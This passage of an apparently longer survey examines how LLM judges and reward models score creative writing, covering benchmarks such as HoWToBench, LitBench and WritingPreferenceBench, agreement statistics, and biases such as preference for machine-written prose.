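HoWToBench and C3EBench use the reference as a standard that a different text can equal or beat. In *FlexMUSE*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) also use it as a target. FlexMUSE is a system that writes illustrated articles about art and architecture. The team collected about 3,000 text-image pairs from Chinese social media and had an LLM judge score the system's articles on five traits, including creativity.

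The judge scored creativity with two prompts. The reference-free prompt asks whether a text has a fresh perspective and avoids clichés. The other includes the human article and tells the judge to score a text higher the closer it is to that article. Under this prompt, a creative text has some artistry and matches the article's style.

The two scores can move in opposite directions. The table shows creativity scores out of 5 after different kinds of training. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model to make a chosen answer more likely and a rejected one less likely.

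| Training | Creativity without reference | Creativity by closeness to reference |
|---|---|---|
| Basic fine-tuning | 3.34 | 2.96 |
| With standard DPO | 3.18 | 3.22 |
| With FlexMUSE's version of DPO | 3.81 | 3.42 |
| Complete system | 4.40 | 3.48 |

Standard DPO lowered the articles' creativity score under the first prompt and raised it under the second. The last step, from FlexMUSE's DPO to the complete system, added 0.59 points on one scale and 0.06 on the other. The choice of prompt therefore greatly affects which changes appear to help.

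The training also pulls FlexMUSE towards the references. In its version of DPO, the chosen answer is the human passage that belongs to an image, and the rejected answers are the other passages from the same article. As expected, FlexMUSE's articles share many more words with the human ones than do those of GPT-4o, which had no such training on this collection (ROUGE-1 scores of 0.55 and 0.19). The gap shows that FlexMUSE learned to write like these social media posts, which is useful if that is the goal, but not that its articles are better.

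### Turning the reference into a checklist

A reference can also supply a list of facts to check. *ExpertLongBench* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2025) uses this method for 11 professional tasks, such as summarizing court cases and writing clinical notes. Each task has a rubric that experts wrote or that builds on an established protocol. The rubric for case summaries has 26 items, including the cause of action (the legal claim) and the remedy the plaintiff wants.

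Scoring takes three steps:

1. A language model goes through the expert's text and extracts the information for each item, or "N/A" if there is none.
2. Another model does the same with the text under evaluation.
3. A judge compares the two entries for each item, in both directions.

Precision is the share of items where the expert's entry contains everything in the model's entry. Recall is the share where the model's entry contains everything in the expert's. The final score combines them:

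F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a rubric has four items. The model gets two completely right and one wrong. For the fourth, the expert wrote that the plaintiff wants damages and an injunction, but the model mentioned only the damages. This item counts towards precision, because the model's answer is correct, but not towards recall, because it is incomplete. Precision is 3/4, recall is 2/4, and F1 is 0.6.

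The best of the 11 models that Ruan and colleagues tested had an average F1 of only 26.8%. The models produced something for more than 67% of the required items, but it was often wrong. A reader judging general quality could easily miss these errors, since a summary can have the right sections and look professional while giving the wrong remedy.

Short factual entries are also easier to judge consistently than whole texts. When GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash compared the same entries on four of the tasks, their chance-corrected agreement was between 0.81 and 0.89, where 1 is perfect.

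The method doesn't transfer well to fiction. A checklist based on the comedy about the mirror might include a vain man, his misunderstanding and the joke at the end. The story about the widow would score zero, however good it was, because these items are the comedy writer's choices, not requirements of the task.

A checklist would suit some of HoWToBench's functional genres better. A contract needs to name the parties, the payment and the consequences of a breach, and a checklist would catch a missing clause that a judge of style might overlook. But the model must also have the facts. In C3EBench's revision task about California's health care crisis, a checklist would penalize a model for leaving out the $35 billion deficit, a figure it never received. For the court cases in ExpertLongBench, the model receives the case documents, which average almost 114,000 tokens (words or parts of words),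 so it has the material for a complete summary.

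## How closely automatic scores match human readers

The main correlations reported for HoWToBench come from one human study. Feng and colleagues randomly sampled 221 of the 1,302 instructions, covering the genres evenly. The sample has 67 completion tasks, 83 guided tasks and 71 open tasks. Nine models answered each instruction, so the study covers 1,989 texts.

The 36 raters all had at least a bachelor's degree and a background in writing. Most had studied subjects such as literature, journalism or psychology, and seven came from engineering and related fields. Each rater received all nine texts for an instruction and scored each one from 1 to 5, and each text had two raters. On completion tasks, a 3 meant an acceptable passage that was weaker than the human one. A 1 or 2 meant the passage broke a basic requirement, such as consistency with the surrounding text. The work took two months.

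The two raters' scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.87 and a Cohen's kappa of 0.71. Kappa measures how much raters agree beyond chance, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If two raters would match on 30% of texts by chance, a kappa of 0.71 means they matched on about 80%.

These figures are high for judgments of writing, but the five raters who agreed best with the others later rechecked all the ratings. Rechecking would tend to raise agreement, and the paper doesn't state whether the figures were calculated before or after it.

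### The methods compared

The table shows each LLM-based method's system-level Pearson correlation with the raters. All of them used GPT-4o as the judge. Ranges give the worst and best single runs. Feng and colleagues report the costs for the comparison.

| Method | Cost | Completion | Guided | Open | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree-of-Writing | $7.34 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| Same traits, equal weights | $7.02 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
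| Detailed rubric, one run | $1.31 | 0.84–0.86 | 0.78–0.82 | 0.89–0.91 | 0.89 |
| Detailed rubric, ten runs | $13.17 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Auto-planning, one run | $0.89 | 0.63–0.73 | 0.78–0.81 | 0.83–0.85 | 0.87–0.88 |
| Auto-planning, ten runs | $8.93 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.88 |

Tree-of-Writing leads on guided tasks and in the overall figure. On open tasks, a single run with the rubric does at least as well for less than a fifth of the cost. It ranks 33 of the 36 pairs of models as the raters do, compared with 32 for Tree-of-Writing. Auto-planning, in which the judge chooses its own criteria, falls clearly behind only on completion tasks.

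The tree's correlation is higher overall than on any single task type. This can happen because a model's average over 221 texts has less random error than its average over 67 to 83, and errors on one task type can offset errors on another.

The methods ranked similarly on the 17-instruction English test, with overall correlations of 0.85 for the Tree-of-Writing, 0.81 for the rubric and 0.69 for auto-planning. On guided tasks, the rubric scored slightly higher than the tree, at 0.85 against 0.82. With about six instructions per task type, gaps this small could easily be due to chance. The paper marks a correlation of 0.65 as statistically significant but not one of 0.82, which can't be right if both compare nine models.

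### How much nine models can show

A correlation over 1,989 texts sounds like solid evidence, but the system-level calculation has only nine data points, one for each model. Fisher's method shows how uncertain this makes the result. It first converts the correlation r into a value z whose error is roughly normal:

z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)], with a standard error of 1/√(n − 3)

For r = 0.93 and n = 9, z is 1.658 and the standard error is 1/√6 = 0.408. The 95% interval for z is

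1.658 ± 1.96 × 0.408 = 0.858 to 2.459

Converting both ends back with r = (e²ᶻ − 1)/(e²ᶻ + 1) gives an interval of 0.70 to 0.99. Equal weights and the rubric both gave 0.89, for which the same steps give an interval of 0.55 to 0.98. The English result of 0.85 has an interval of 0.43 to 0.97. These intervals are only a rough guide, because the calculation treats the models as a random sample from a larger population, which they aren't.

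The Tree-of-Writing probably ranks models in roughly the right order, since even 0.70 is a strong correlation. The evidence that it ranks them better than the simpler methods is much weaker. The overlapping intervals don't settle this, because all the methods scored the same texts and probably share many errors. By Williams's test, which accounts for this dependence, the difference between 0.93 and 0.89 is significant only if the two methods' average scores correlate above about 0.99. That is possible for the tree and its equal-weight version, which use the same trait scores, but the paper doesn't report their correlation.

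A judge's scores can also correlate highly with human readers' scores even if the judge can't separate similar models. Suppose four of nine models are almost equally good, and a judge orders those four at random but gets every other pair right. It will order 33 of the 36 pairs correctly on average, the same as Tree-of-Writing's result. HoWToBench does include four models this close together, with overall scores between 5.34 and 5.43. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) raises the same problem for search engines, where LLM judges may agree with people on the overall ranking but miss small, meaningful differences between the best systems.

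### Agreement on individual texts

An appendix to the HoWToBench paper compares model judges' scores for individual texts with human scores. Five models, including GPT-4o, GLM-4 and DeepSeek-V3, scored guided and open texts by three of the tested models. DeepSeek-V3's scores correlated best with the human scores, while Feng and colleagues call the correlations for GPT-4o and GLM-4 "very poor". Yet GPT-4o was the judge used to get the figure of 0.93 for ranking models.

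The choice of texts may make the judges look worse than they are. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GLM-4-plus, which wrote the texts, are fairly close in overall quality, and correlations tend to be lower when differences are smaller. This could also explain why people agreed less here, with a kappa of 0.56 and a Pearson correlation of 0.67.

The judges' scores correlated above 0.5 with one another. Feng and colleagues take this as a sign of shared biases. If they are right, averaging several judges' scores would remove only part of the error.

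### LitBench: 2,480 pairs of Reddit stories

Tests on pairs of texts avoid the problem of small samples, because every pair is a data point. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a judge can pick which of two human-written stories on the same prompt got more upvotes on r/WritingPrompts. The test has 2,480 pairs. The stories average 550 words and date from 2023 or later, which makes it less likely that the judges had seen them in training.

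Raw upvotes favor early stories, which have more time to collect them. Fein and colleagues therefore kept a pair only if the more popular story appeared later. Both stories needed at least 10 upvotes, and the gap had to be at least 25% of the winner's total. In the remaining pairs, the winner was longer 65% of the time, so a judge could have done well just by picking the longer story. To prevent this, the researchers removed pairs until longer and shorter winners were balanced.

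Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the best judge without special training, at 73% agreement with human readers. DeepSeek-R1 reached 71%, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini 70%, and the small Llama-3.1-8B only 58%.

Fein and colleagues then trained reward models, which learn to predict people's preferences, on 43,827 pairs of older stories. One kind gives each story a score and is trained with the same formula as Ren and colleagues' model for W²Bench. A version with only 8 billion parameters reached 78%. Another kind reads both stories and picks the better one. It also reached 78%, but fell to 72% when it had to write out its reasoning first.

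The trained models seem to have learned much that is specific to this forum. In one check, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 wrote new stories on 40 of the prompts, 64 per prompt, and the reward model ranked them. Crowd workers preferred the story it ranked best over the one it ranked worst only 56.4% of the time. This may be partly because individual choices are noisier than vote totals. On five outside tests of writing quality, the model's accuracy ranged from 47% to 67%, and was 52% over all 4,736 pairs.

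Upvotes also make some labels unreliable. The rules allow a pair in which one story has 14 upvotes and the other 10. If readers liked both equally, 24 votes would still split at least that unevenly more than half the time, and a judge could predict the winner only by luck.

More recent results come from small models. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested six published reward models on LitBench, which scored between 57% and 70%. The researchers also trained Gemma3-12B to judge, using LitBench's training pairs and many other kinds of data. A judge rewarded only for picking the right text can succeed half the time with worthless reasons, so the researchers also rewarded critiques that covered the points a human critic would make.

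| Training of Gemma3-12B | LitBench accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 67.0% |
| Reward for the right verdict only | 66.7% |
| Direct preference optimization | 69.3% |
| Reward for verdict and critique | 69.6% |

Rewarding the critique worked better than rewarding the verdict alone, but simple training on preferred and rejected texts did almost as well. A difference of 0.3 points is about seven pairs.

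### WritingPreferenceBench: pairs matched for correctness

A judge can do well on ordinary pairs of texts by spotting mistakes, since a story with broken grammar usually loses. Ying, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, tried to remove this shortcut. Their benchmark, WritingPreferenceBench, has 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs from 51 categories, including poetry, advertising and fantasy. Twenty models wrote the texts, and an automatic filter removed about 15% of them for serious grammatical errors, factual inconsistencies or failure to follow the prompt.

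Eleven annotators with eight hours of training scored the remaining texts from 0 to 3, with 0 for a fundamental failure, 1 for formulaic work, 2 for competent but predictable work, and 3 for work creative enough to publish. A pair of texts entered the benchmark if at least two of three annotators preferred the same text, the scores differed by at least one point, and the lengths did not differ greatly. Length was matched only loosely, since the lengths of the preferred English texts vary about three times as much as those of the rejected ones.

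The 14 LLM judges agreed with the annotators on 53.9% of pairs on average. Doubao-1.5-Pro did best in English with 68.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did best in Chinese with 62.7%. OpenAI's o3 reached 48.1% in English and 42.0% in Chinese. With 600 Chinese pairs, 42% is too far below half to be chance, so o3 seems to have consistently favored qualities that the annotators disliked. The overall average, which Ying and colleagues describe as indistinguishable from guessing, hides the fact that some judges were clearly better than chance and one was clearly worse.

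The highlighted 81.8% accuracy for reward models that write out their reasoning is the English result of the best one, RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B. The three such models tested averaged 67% in English and 62% in Chinese. Reward models that only output a score averaged 52.7%, but two of those models have identical results in seven of the eight English genres, which suggests a copying error. Reasoning lowered accuracy on LitBench, so the two benchmarks don't support a general rule about whether a judge should reason before choosing.

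Ying and colleagues stress how much accuracy varies by genre. On Chinese poetry, one reward model scores 18.2% and another 81.8%. Almost all the accuracies for that genre are multiples of one eleventh, so the set probably contains only 11 pairs, of which the two models got 2 and 9 right. The evidence for a genre effect is stronger for English scripts. Although there seem to be only 23 pairs, 13 of the 14 judges scored below 50%, so they appear to share a bias toward scripts that the annotators liked less.

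### LongJudgeBench: newer judges

Newer models also struggle with these pairs. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) introduced LongJudgeBench, which combines six sets of human judgments on research reports, scientific surveys and other long texts. Its creative part consists of 263 pairs from WritingPreferenceBench. These texts average about 3,500 tokens, longer than most stories in HoWToBench or LitBench.

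Every judge saw each pair twice, with the order of the texts swapped. A judge that picks whichever text comes first is right in one of the two orders, so it scores 50% on that pair. The last column of the table excludes such pairs and shows how often the judge was right when it chose the same text both times.

| Judge | Agreement with people | Pairs where the order changed the verdict | Agreement on the other pairs |
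|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 64% | 21% | 68% |
| Qwen3-32B, without reasoning | 62% | 16% | 64% |
| GLM-5.1 | 59% | 18% | 61% |
| Qwen3-Max | 59% | 43% | 65% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 58% | 62% | 72% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 56% | 11% | 57% |
| GPT-5.2 | 53% | 46% | 55% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 51% | 79% | 55% |

DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose the same text in both orders on only 100 of the 263 pairs, but it was right on 72 of those 100. Someone using it could discard the verdicts that change with the order and trust the rest more. This doesn't work for every judge, since Kimi-K2.6 was the most consistent but its consistent verdicts were only slightly better than guessing. With 263 pairs, each accuracy has a margin of error of up to six percentage points, so the ranking of the judges in the middle of the table is uncertain.

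Giving the judges a rubric helped only GPT-5.2, whose accuracy rose from 53% to 57%. Accuracy on the creative pairs didn't fall as the texts got longer, so length wasn't the main difficulty. Chen and colleagues had no suitable human references for these pairs. GPT-5.2's 53% is close to the 56% it reached without a reference on C3EBench's open tasks, although the pairs in the two tests differ in many other ways.

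A judge's ranking of two models can also reverse when the scoring format changes. *POLARIS* (2026), a project that trains small models to write long stories, compared three current judges. Using a rubric, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave Claude Opus 4.6 an average of 83.0 and GPT-5.4-mini 74.9. In direct comparisons, it preferred Opus only 9% of the time. These results can't both match readers' preferences, so evidence that a judge matches readers in one format doesn't show that it matches them in the other.

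### The highest score a judge can reach

Readers disagree with one another, so even a perfect judge can't agree with all of them. One way to estimate the limit is to treat each rating as a shared opinion of the text plus an individual error. If two readers' scores have a correlation of r, the reliability of the average of k readers is

R = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

A judge that knew the readers' shared opinion exactly would have a correlation of √R with their average score. The lower human agreement figure in HoWToBench's appendix is r = 0.67 with k = 2, which gives an R of 0.80 and limits the judge's correlation to 0.90. The higher figure, r = 0.87, raises that limit to 0.96.

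When r is 0.67, this limit is 0.90 for single texts. It is higher than the agreement between two people because both make individual errors and a perfect judge makes none. A third reader as reliable as the other two would have a correlation of only 0.73 with their average. A judge with a correlation of 0.80 would therefore be better than an extra reader but could still improve.

For pairs, the limit depends on how reliable the labels are. Suppose each annotator has a probability q of choosing the text that most readers would prefer. A majority of three annotators then chooses that text with probability

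q³ + 3q²(1 − q)

If q is 0.7, even a judge that always picked the text most readers prefer would agree with the labels on only 78% of pairs. If q is 0.8, it would agree on 90%.

WritingPreferenceBench's rule that two of three annotators must agree does little to raise the limit, because when three people each choose one of two texts, at least two always agree. The rule excludes a pair only if some annotators score both texts equally. The required gap of one point is more useful because it removes close cases. The best reward model's 81.8% suggests that the limit in English is at least about that high, so unreliable labels can't explain most of the judges' results in the 50s.

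The calculation assumes that most readers share the same taste. For the story about the widow at the mirror, half the readers might love its restraint and the other half find it dull. In that case, a 50% agreement rate wouldn't show a flaw in the judge, and the average human score wouldn't match either group's opinion.

### When a ranking is reliable but single scores are not

Scoring more texts reduces the effect of a judge's random errors, but not of its bias towards one model. Suppose model A is better than model B by 0.3 points on a ten-point scale, and the judge's errors on single texts have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. If each model writes N texts and the errors are independent, the error in the difference between their averages has a standard deviation of 1.5 × √(2/N). The second column shows how often the judge will rank A above B. The third shows how often it will do so if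 it also adds 0.4 points to every text by B, perhaps because it overrates B's ornate style.

| Texts per model | A ranked first, random errors only | A ranked first, judge favors B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 48% |
| 20 | 74% | 42% |
| 71 | 88% | 35% |
| 221 | 98% | 24% |
| 2,000 | Almost 100% | 2% |

If the judge's errors are only random, it ranks the two models in the wrong order about one time in eight with 71 texts per model, the number of open tasks in HoWToBench's human study. With all 221 texts, that falls to about one time in 50. If the judge favors B, adding texts makes the wrong ranking more certain.

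LLM judges that agree weakly with people on individual comparisons can still rank systems well, but they can also rank them badly, as a study outside creative writing shows. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026), five LLM judges compared about 4,000 pairs of answers from nine AI systems, which people had also voted on. The judges' median kappa with the voters was 0.22. Two judges ordered 34 of the 36 pairs of systems as the votes did, two got 30 right, and one got 21, close to the 18 expected from guessing. A majority vote of all five judges got 32 right, fewer than the best two judges got individually.

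The number of correctly ordered pairs doesn't show whether a judge's mistakes are random or systematic. Researchers could use HoWToBench's human ratings to help find out. For each model, they could put the human and judge scores on the same scale, subtract the human scores from the judge's, and average the differences over the 221 texts. If the result is about the same for every model, the judge is equally strict or lenient with all of them. If it is much higher for one model, the judge favors that model, and scoring more texts won't correct the ranking.

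## Preference for machine-written text and other errors of LLM judges

A judge that is equally lenient with every model can still rank the models correctly, but it rates their writing closer to human writing than readers would. This is probably the most serious error a judge can make in a test that uses human texts as its standard.

### A near tie for readers but not for the judge

Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, took 100 human stories from the WritingPrompts collection. They had five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, write 20 stories each for other prompts from the same collection. A group of 115 people rated the stories from 1 to 5 on 11 dimensions without knowing who had written them. They gave 441 sets of ratings, or about two per story. Llama-3.3-70B rated the same stories, one dimension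 at a time. The table shows the average scores on seven of the dimensions.

| Dimension | Readers, human stories | Readers, machine stories | Judge, human stories | Judge, machine stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |
| Originality | 3.13 | 3.18 | 4.68 | 5.00 |
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Fluency | 3.44 | 3.63 | 4.43 | 5.00 |
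| Authenticity | 3.27 | 3.50 | 4.42 | 4.97 |
| Elaboration | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 |

Readers rated the machine stories significantly higher on authenticity and elaboration (richness of detail), with no clear difference on the other nine dimensions. The LLM judge favored the machine stories on all 11 dimensions and gave every machine story a perfect 5 on six of them, including originality and creativity.

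Averaged over all dimensions, readers scored the machine stories 0.14 points higher than the human stories, and the judge scored them 0.40 points higher. The judge's true preference may be stronger, because the scale left little room for higher scores. On creativity, the judge gave the human stories 4.90 out of 5, so the machine stories could score at most 0.10 higher.

Translation could have made the study's two groups of stories seem more alike than they were. About 91% of the readers were native Italian speakers, and every story was available in Italian. Gemini 3 Pro translated the human-written stories, so anyone who chose the Italian version read them in a machine's phrasing. Another weakness is that the judge's prompt left out the writing prompts, although one dimension, usefulness, depends on whether a story answers its prompt.

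Llama's error as a judge seems to be a preference for machine-written prose in general. Tutone and colleagues call it self-preference, but Llama wrote none of the stories. Other judges may not share this preference.

### StoryAlign: choosing the human story

In *StoryAlign*, Xia, Peng and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in reward models. Their benchmark, StoryRMB, has 1,133 story prompts, each with one preferred story and three rejected ones. For 509 prompts, the preferred story is a human-written one from WritingPrompts, and models wrote the other three. For the remaining 624, models wrote all four.

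GPT-4o was the best existing judge and picked the preferred story 66.3% of the time. Several reward models did worse than the 25% expected from guessing, and the lowest scored 14.9%. Existing models generally did much worse when the preferred story was human-written. With a judging method from Chhun and colleagues, accuracy was 94% on prompts with only machine-written stories and 54% on prompts that included a human-written one. If the judge chose among all four stories, 54% is still more than twice the accuracy expected from guessing.

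The researchers' labeling method probably exaggerates the gap. They started with 600 human stories, assumed that each was better than the three machine stories, and had annotators confirm this or mark the case as unsure. The annotators confirmed 509 and were unsure about 91, so no machine story was recorded as better. In HoWToBench, experts preferred a model's text to the human one in 10.5% of cases. If some of the machine stories in StoryRMB were also better, a judge that correctly preferred them would be marked wrong.

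By contrast, an LLM judge is likely to agree with labels for the all-machine prompts that other LLMs supplied. For 394 of these 624 prompts, four LLMs ranked the stories, and annotators then checked the ranking. If an annotator couldn't decide, the LLMs' ranking stood.

Xia and colleagues then trained their own reward model, StoryReward, on about 100,000 pairs of stories. The version based on Qwen3-8B reached 75.0%, up from 53.5% before training, and did better than existing models on prompts with a human story. The training pairs included:

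- about 30,000 human stories, each paired with a version that a language model had deliberately made worse, for example by changing the ending
- about 10,000 pairs of machine-written continuations, where the preferred one came from a model that had seen how the human author continued
- about 6,000 pairs of human stories, where the preferred one had more readers

In most of the other pairs, a language model had chosen between two machine-written stories.

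In a simpler first attempt, the researchers used human stories directly as the preferred texts and machine stories as the rejected ones, but the resulting model scored below 30%. They suspect that it learned to recognize superficial features of human prose instead of quality. This can't be the whole explanation, because a model that always recognized the human story and guessed on the other prompts would have scored about 59%. The trained model therefore didn't reliably identify even the human stories in the benchmark.

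StoryReward may also have a new bias. The stories it picks have more extreme variation in sentence length than the benchmark's preferred stories, and Xia and colleagues suggest that it treats this human-like rhythm as a sign of quality. It also does worse on the all-machine prompts. Some of the improvement could therefore come from replacing a preference for machine prose with a preference for the habits of human writers, many of them from the same forum as the test stories.

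### Familiar phrasing, polish and labels

One possible cause is that judges like phrasing that they find easy to predict. Researchers measure predictability with perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

Here N is the number of tokens in the text, and pᵢ is the probability a language model assigned to token i given the earlier tokens. A perplexity of 10 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

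In Tutone and colleagues' study, the judge gave higher scores on all 11 dimensions to stories with lower perplexity, meaning more predictable text. Among the creative qualities, the relationship was strongest for originality and novelty, so the judge tended to rate more predictable prose as more original. Readers also slightly preferred predictable stories, but the correlations between perplexity and their ratings were no stronger than −0.23.

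Another possible cause is that the judge favors polished writing. When readers called a story creative, they usually also found it novel, original and surprising. The judge's creativity scores were most closely related to elaboration and unrelated to surprise. On the human stories, the judge's ratings for surprise had a Kendall correlation of 0.01 with readers' ratings, compared with 0.31 for elaboration.

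These results don't separate the two causes, polish and familiarity, because polished prose is usually predictable as well. To separate them, researchers could correct the spelling and grammar of the human stories without changing the phrasing and, in a separate test, have a model rephrase the stories while keeping their plots and mistakes. Polish would be the better explanation if the corrections closed most of the gap, and familiarity would be if only the rephrasing did.

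*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) removed differences in prose by having ten models each choose 20 elements for a story from the same list of 200 one-sentence descriptions of events, characters, settings and styles. Each model did this 30 times, and all ten then rated the 300 selections on a seven-point scale.

Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores than other models' selections. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 4.88 against 3.79, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections among the best. After Chae and colleagues excluded two judges that gave almost everything the same scores and adjusted for selection quality and judge strictness, the average self-preference was 0.003 points.

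The models' choices were distinctive enough for a simple classifier to identify the source of a selection 51% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Familiar choices therefore don't seem to earn higher scores. The experiment can't show whether familiar phrasing earns higher scores, because every model used the same sentences.

In a second experiment, Chae and colleagues told the judges, sometimes falsely, that a selection was either "your own selection" or the work of another language model. Selections labeled as the judge's own scored 0.43 points higher on average, while the true source made almost no difference (0.02 points). All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label. Compared with their earlier ratings without labels, six of them scored selections higher when these were labeled as their own and lower when they were labeled as another model's.

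The effect also appeared with full texts. For research proposals rated from 1 to 10, the "own" label raised overall scores by about 0.2 points but lowered feasibility scores by about 0.1, so it didn't make judges more generous on every criterion.

The judge used by Tutone and colleagues received no authorship labels, so labels can't explain their results. Labels could even favor human texts. Chae and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Marioriyad and colleagues in which judges preferred texts labeled as written by an expert, then those labeled as human-written, then those labeled as machine-written. A test that names the author of each text may therefore have a different bias from a blind one.

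### Does a fixed score for the human text help?

HoWToBench fixes the human reference's score at 6 on most traits, so a judge can't mark the human text down on those traits, but it can still score the model's text too high.

Suppose readers find two stories about the mirror equally good, but the judge is biased toward machine-written prose. The human story's score is fixed at 6, and the judge gives the model's story a 7. The bias is still there, but it is harder to notice because only the model's score can change.

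The word "reference" could push scores the other way. The prompt for logic calls the human text a "standard of excellence", which might make a judge reluctant to rate anything above it. Researchers could measure both effects by swapping the texts. Let m be the judge's preference for machine prose in points, and r the number of points that any text loses because the other one is the reference. If readers consider the two texts equal, then

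model's text scored against the human reference = 6 + m − r

human text scored against the model's text = 6 − m − r

If the scores are 6.3 and 5.5, m is half the difference, or 0.4, and r is 0.1. Feng and colleagues tried machine-written references but reported only how well the judges then ranked the models, not how a human text scored when it was being evaluated.

In their sample of 50 texts, impression scores averaged almost a point higher than content scores. The impression prompt includes the human text without a score, so giving the reference a fixed score may make judges stricter, although the two prompts also concern different qualities of the text. Greater strictness wouldn't remove a preference for machine prose.

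The judge also has to take the meaning of the 6 from the prompt, and current judges don't do this reliably. In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) reversed rating scales so that, for example, 1 rather than 5 meant excellent. They converted the resulting scores back to the original scale and compared them with the original scores. In 34 of the 35 combinations of seven judges and five benchmarks, reversing the scale changed more scores than repeating the original prompt did.

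On a ten-point scale for chat answers, GPT-4o-mini gave the same score 77% of the time when the prompt was repeated and 50% when the scale was reversed. The benchmarks cover general tasks such as summaries and chat, not creative writing in particular. But if a judge tends to give competent texts a 7 or 8, it may do so even when the prompt says that a competent human text should get a 6. Kim and colleagues suggest scoring each text on both the original and reversed scales and averaging the results.

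### GPT-4o as judge and contestant

HoWToBench ranks ten models, including GPT-4o, which is also the judge in Feng and colleagues' comparison of scoring methods. GPT-4o came third overall and first on completion tasks. The paper's method description mentions "several LLMs" as judges, so it is unclear whether GPT-4o alone produced the published ranking.

The human ratings limit how far GPT-4o could have raised its own rank. Across all tasks, the Tree-of-Writing ordered only three pairs of models differently from the raters. Moving one model up three places reverses three pairs, so even if all three errors involved GPT-4o, it gained at most three places among the nine models in the human study. This limit is loose, since three places could separate a leading model from an average one. On completion tasks, where GPT-4o came first, six pairs were in the wrong order.

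Chae and colleagues' blind experiment is somewhat reassuring, but their judges didn't see one another's prose. HoWToBench's judges read whole texts, whose phrasing may be more familiar to the model that wrote them. Feng and colleagues also tried Gemini 2.0 Flash, GLM-4 and two DeepSeek models as judges, but switching to one of these wouldn't solve the problem, because the benchmark ranks them too. The simplest remedy is a judge from a company with no model in the ranking, though it could still prefer machine prose to human prose, as Llama did.

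### Damaged texts and texts in the wrong genre

A useful score should also fall when a text gets worse. To test this, Feng and colleagues altered their sample of 50 model-written texts in six ways. They deleted up to three paragraphs or sentences, repeated up to three paragraphs elsewhere, or converted the text into a commentary, a letter, an official document or a poem. The table shows the average change in score. Tree-of-Writing and auto-planning use ten-point scales, while BLEU and BLEURT scores run roughly from 0 to 100 here.

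| Change to the text | Tree-of-Writing | Auto-planning | BLEU | BLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average before the change | 5.41 | 6.82 | 24.66 | 37.43 |
| Parts deleted | −0.36 | −0.06 | −7.27 | −2.07 |
| Paragraphs repeated | −0.49 | −0.30 | +4.23 | −0.35 |
| Turned into a commentary | −0.30 | +0.08 | +0.97 | −2.37 |
| Turned into a letter | −0.31 | +0.04 | +1.21 | +1.55 |
| Turned into an official document | −0.97 | +0.20 | −1.56 | +3.20 |
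| Turned into a poem | −0.62 | +0.82 | −8.50 | +1.91 |

Only the Tree-of-Writing score fell every time. Auto-planning scores barely changed when parts of the text were missing, and they rose for poems that nobody had requested. When given a poem, a judge that picks its own criteria may choose ones that suit poetry rather than the genre in the instruction.

The paper gives no margins of error, and across 50 texts, changes such as +0.04 or +0.08 are practically zero. The test also leaves out the detailed rubric, the Tree-of-Writing's closest competitor at ranking models, so it is unclear whether the tree itself makes the scores more robust or whether any detailed set of criteria would have the same effect.

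Tree-of-Writing also penalized altered texts only mildly. Texts with repeated paragraphs still averaged 4.92, more than the lowest-ranked model's average of 4.59 for undamaged texts. Most readers would probably object more strongly to a story that repeated whole paragraphs in the wrong places. Converting texts to letters lowered the content score by only 0.10, and most of the overall drop came from format and impression. The smaller changes may partly reflect texts that already belonged to the new genre, which the paper doesn't mention excluding.

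### Polished but empty prose

All six changes either damage a text or give it the wrong form. None of them makes a text sound more impressive without making it better. A judge that gave a lower score to any altered text would pass this test, even if it couldn't recognize an improvement.

For example, the story about the widow at the mirror might end with "She saw only herself and went back to her ironing." A model could change this to "In the silvered hush of the glass, she saw only herself, a lone candle against all the evenings that would never come." The new version adds two metaphors but no event or insight, and it cuts the ironing, which showed how little it troubled her to see only herself.

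Adding metaphors to a story might raise its Tree-of-Writing scores for language, emotion and the ending, because these traits overlap. But the method also penalizes forced metaphors and exaggerated emotion, so the score could fall instead. Researchers could test this by adding ornament to human and machine stories without changing the events, having readers confirm that the stories hadn't improved, and checking whether the scores rose. They could test padding the same way, since length can also affect scores.

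This gap matters more when researchers use scores to train models than when they use them only to rank models. A common method, which Xia and colleagues also tested, is to generate 16 stories and keep the one with the highest score. Suppose that a judge's score is the story's real quality plus a bonus for ornament, and that the two are independent and normally distributed, with the bonus having half the standard deviation of quality. On average, the highest-scoring story will be about 1.6 standard deviations above the mean in quality, but also about 0.8 above the mean in ornament.

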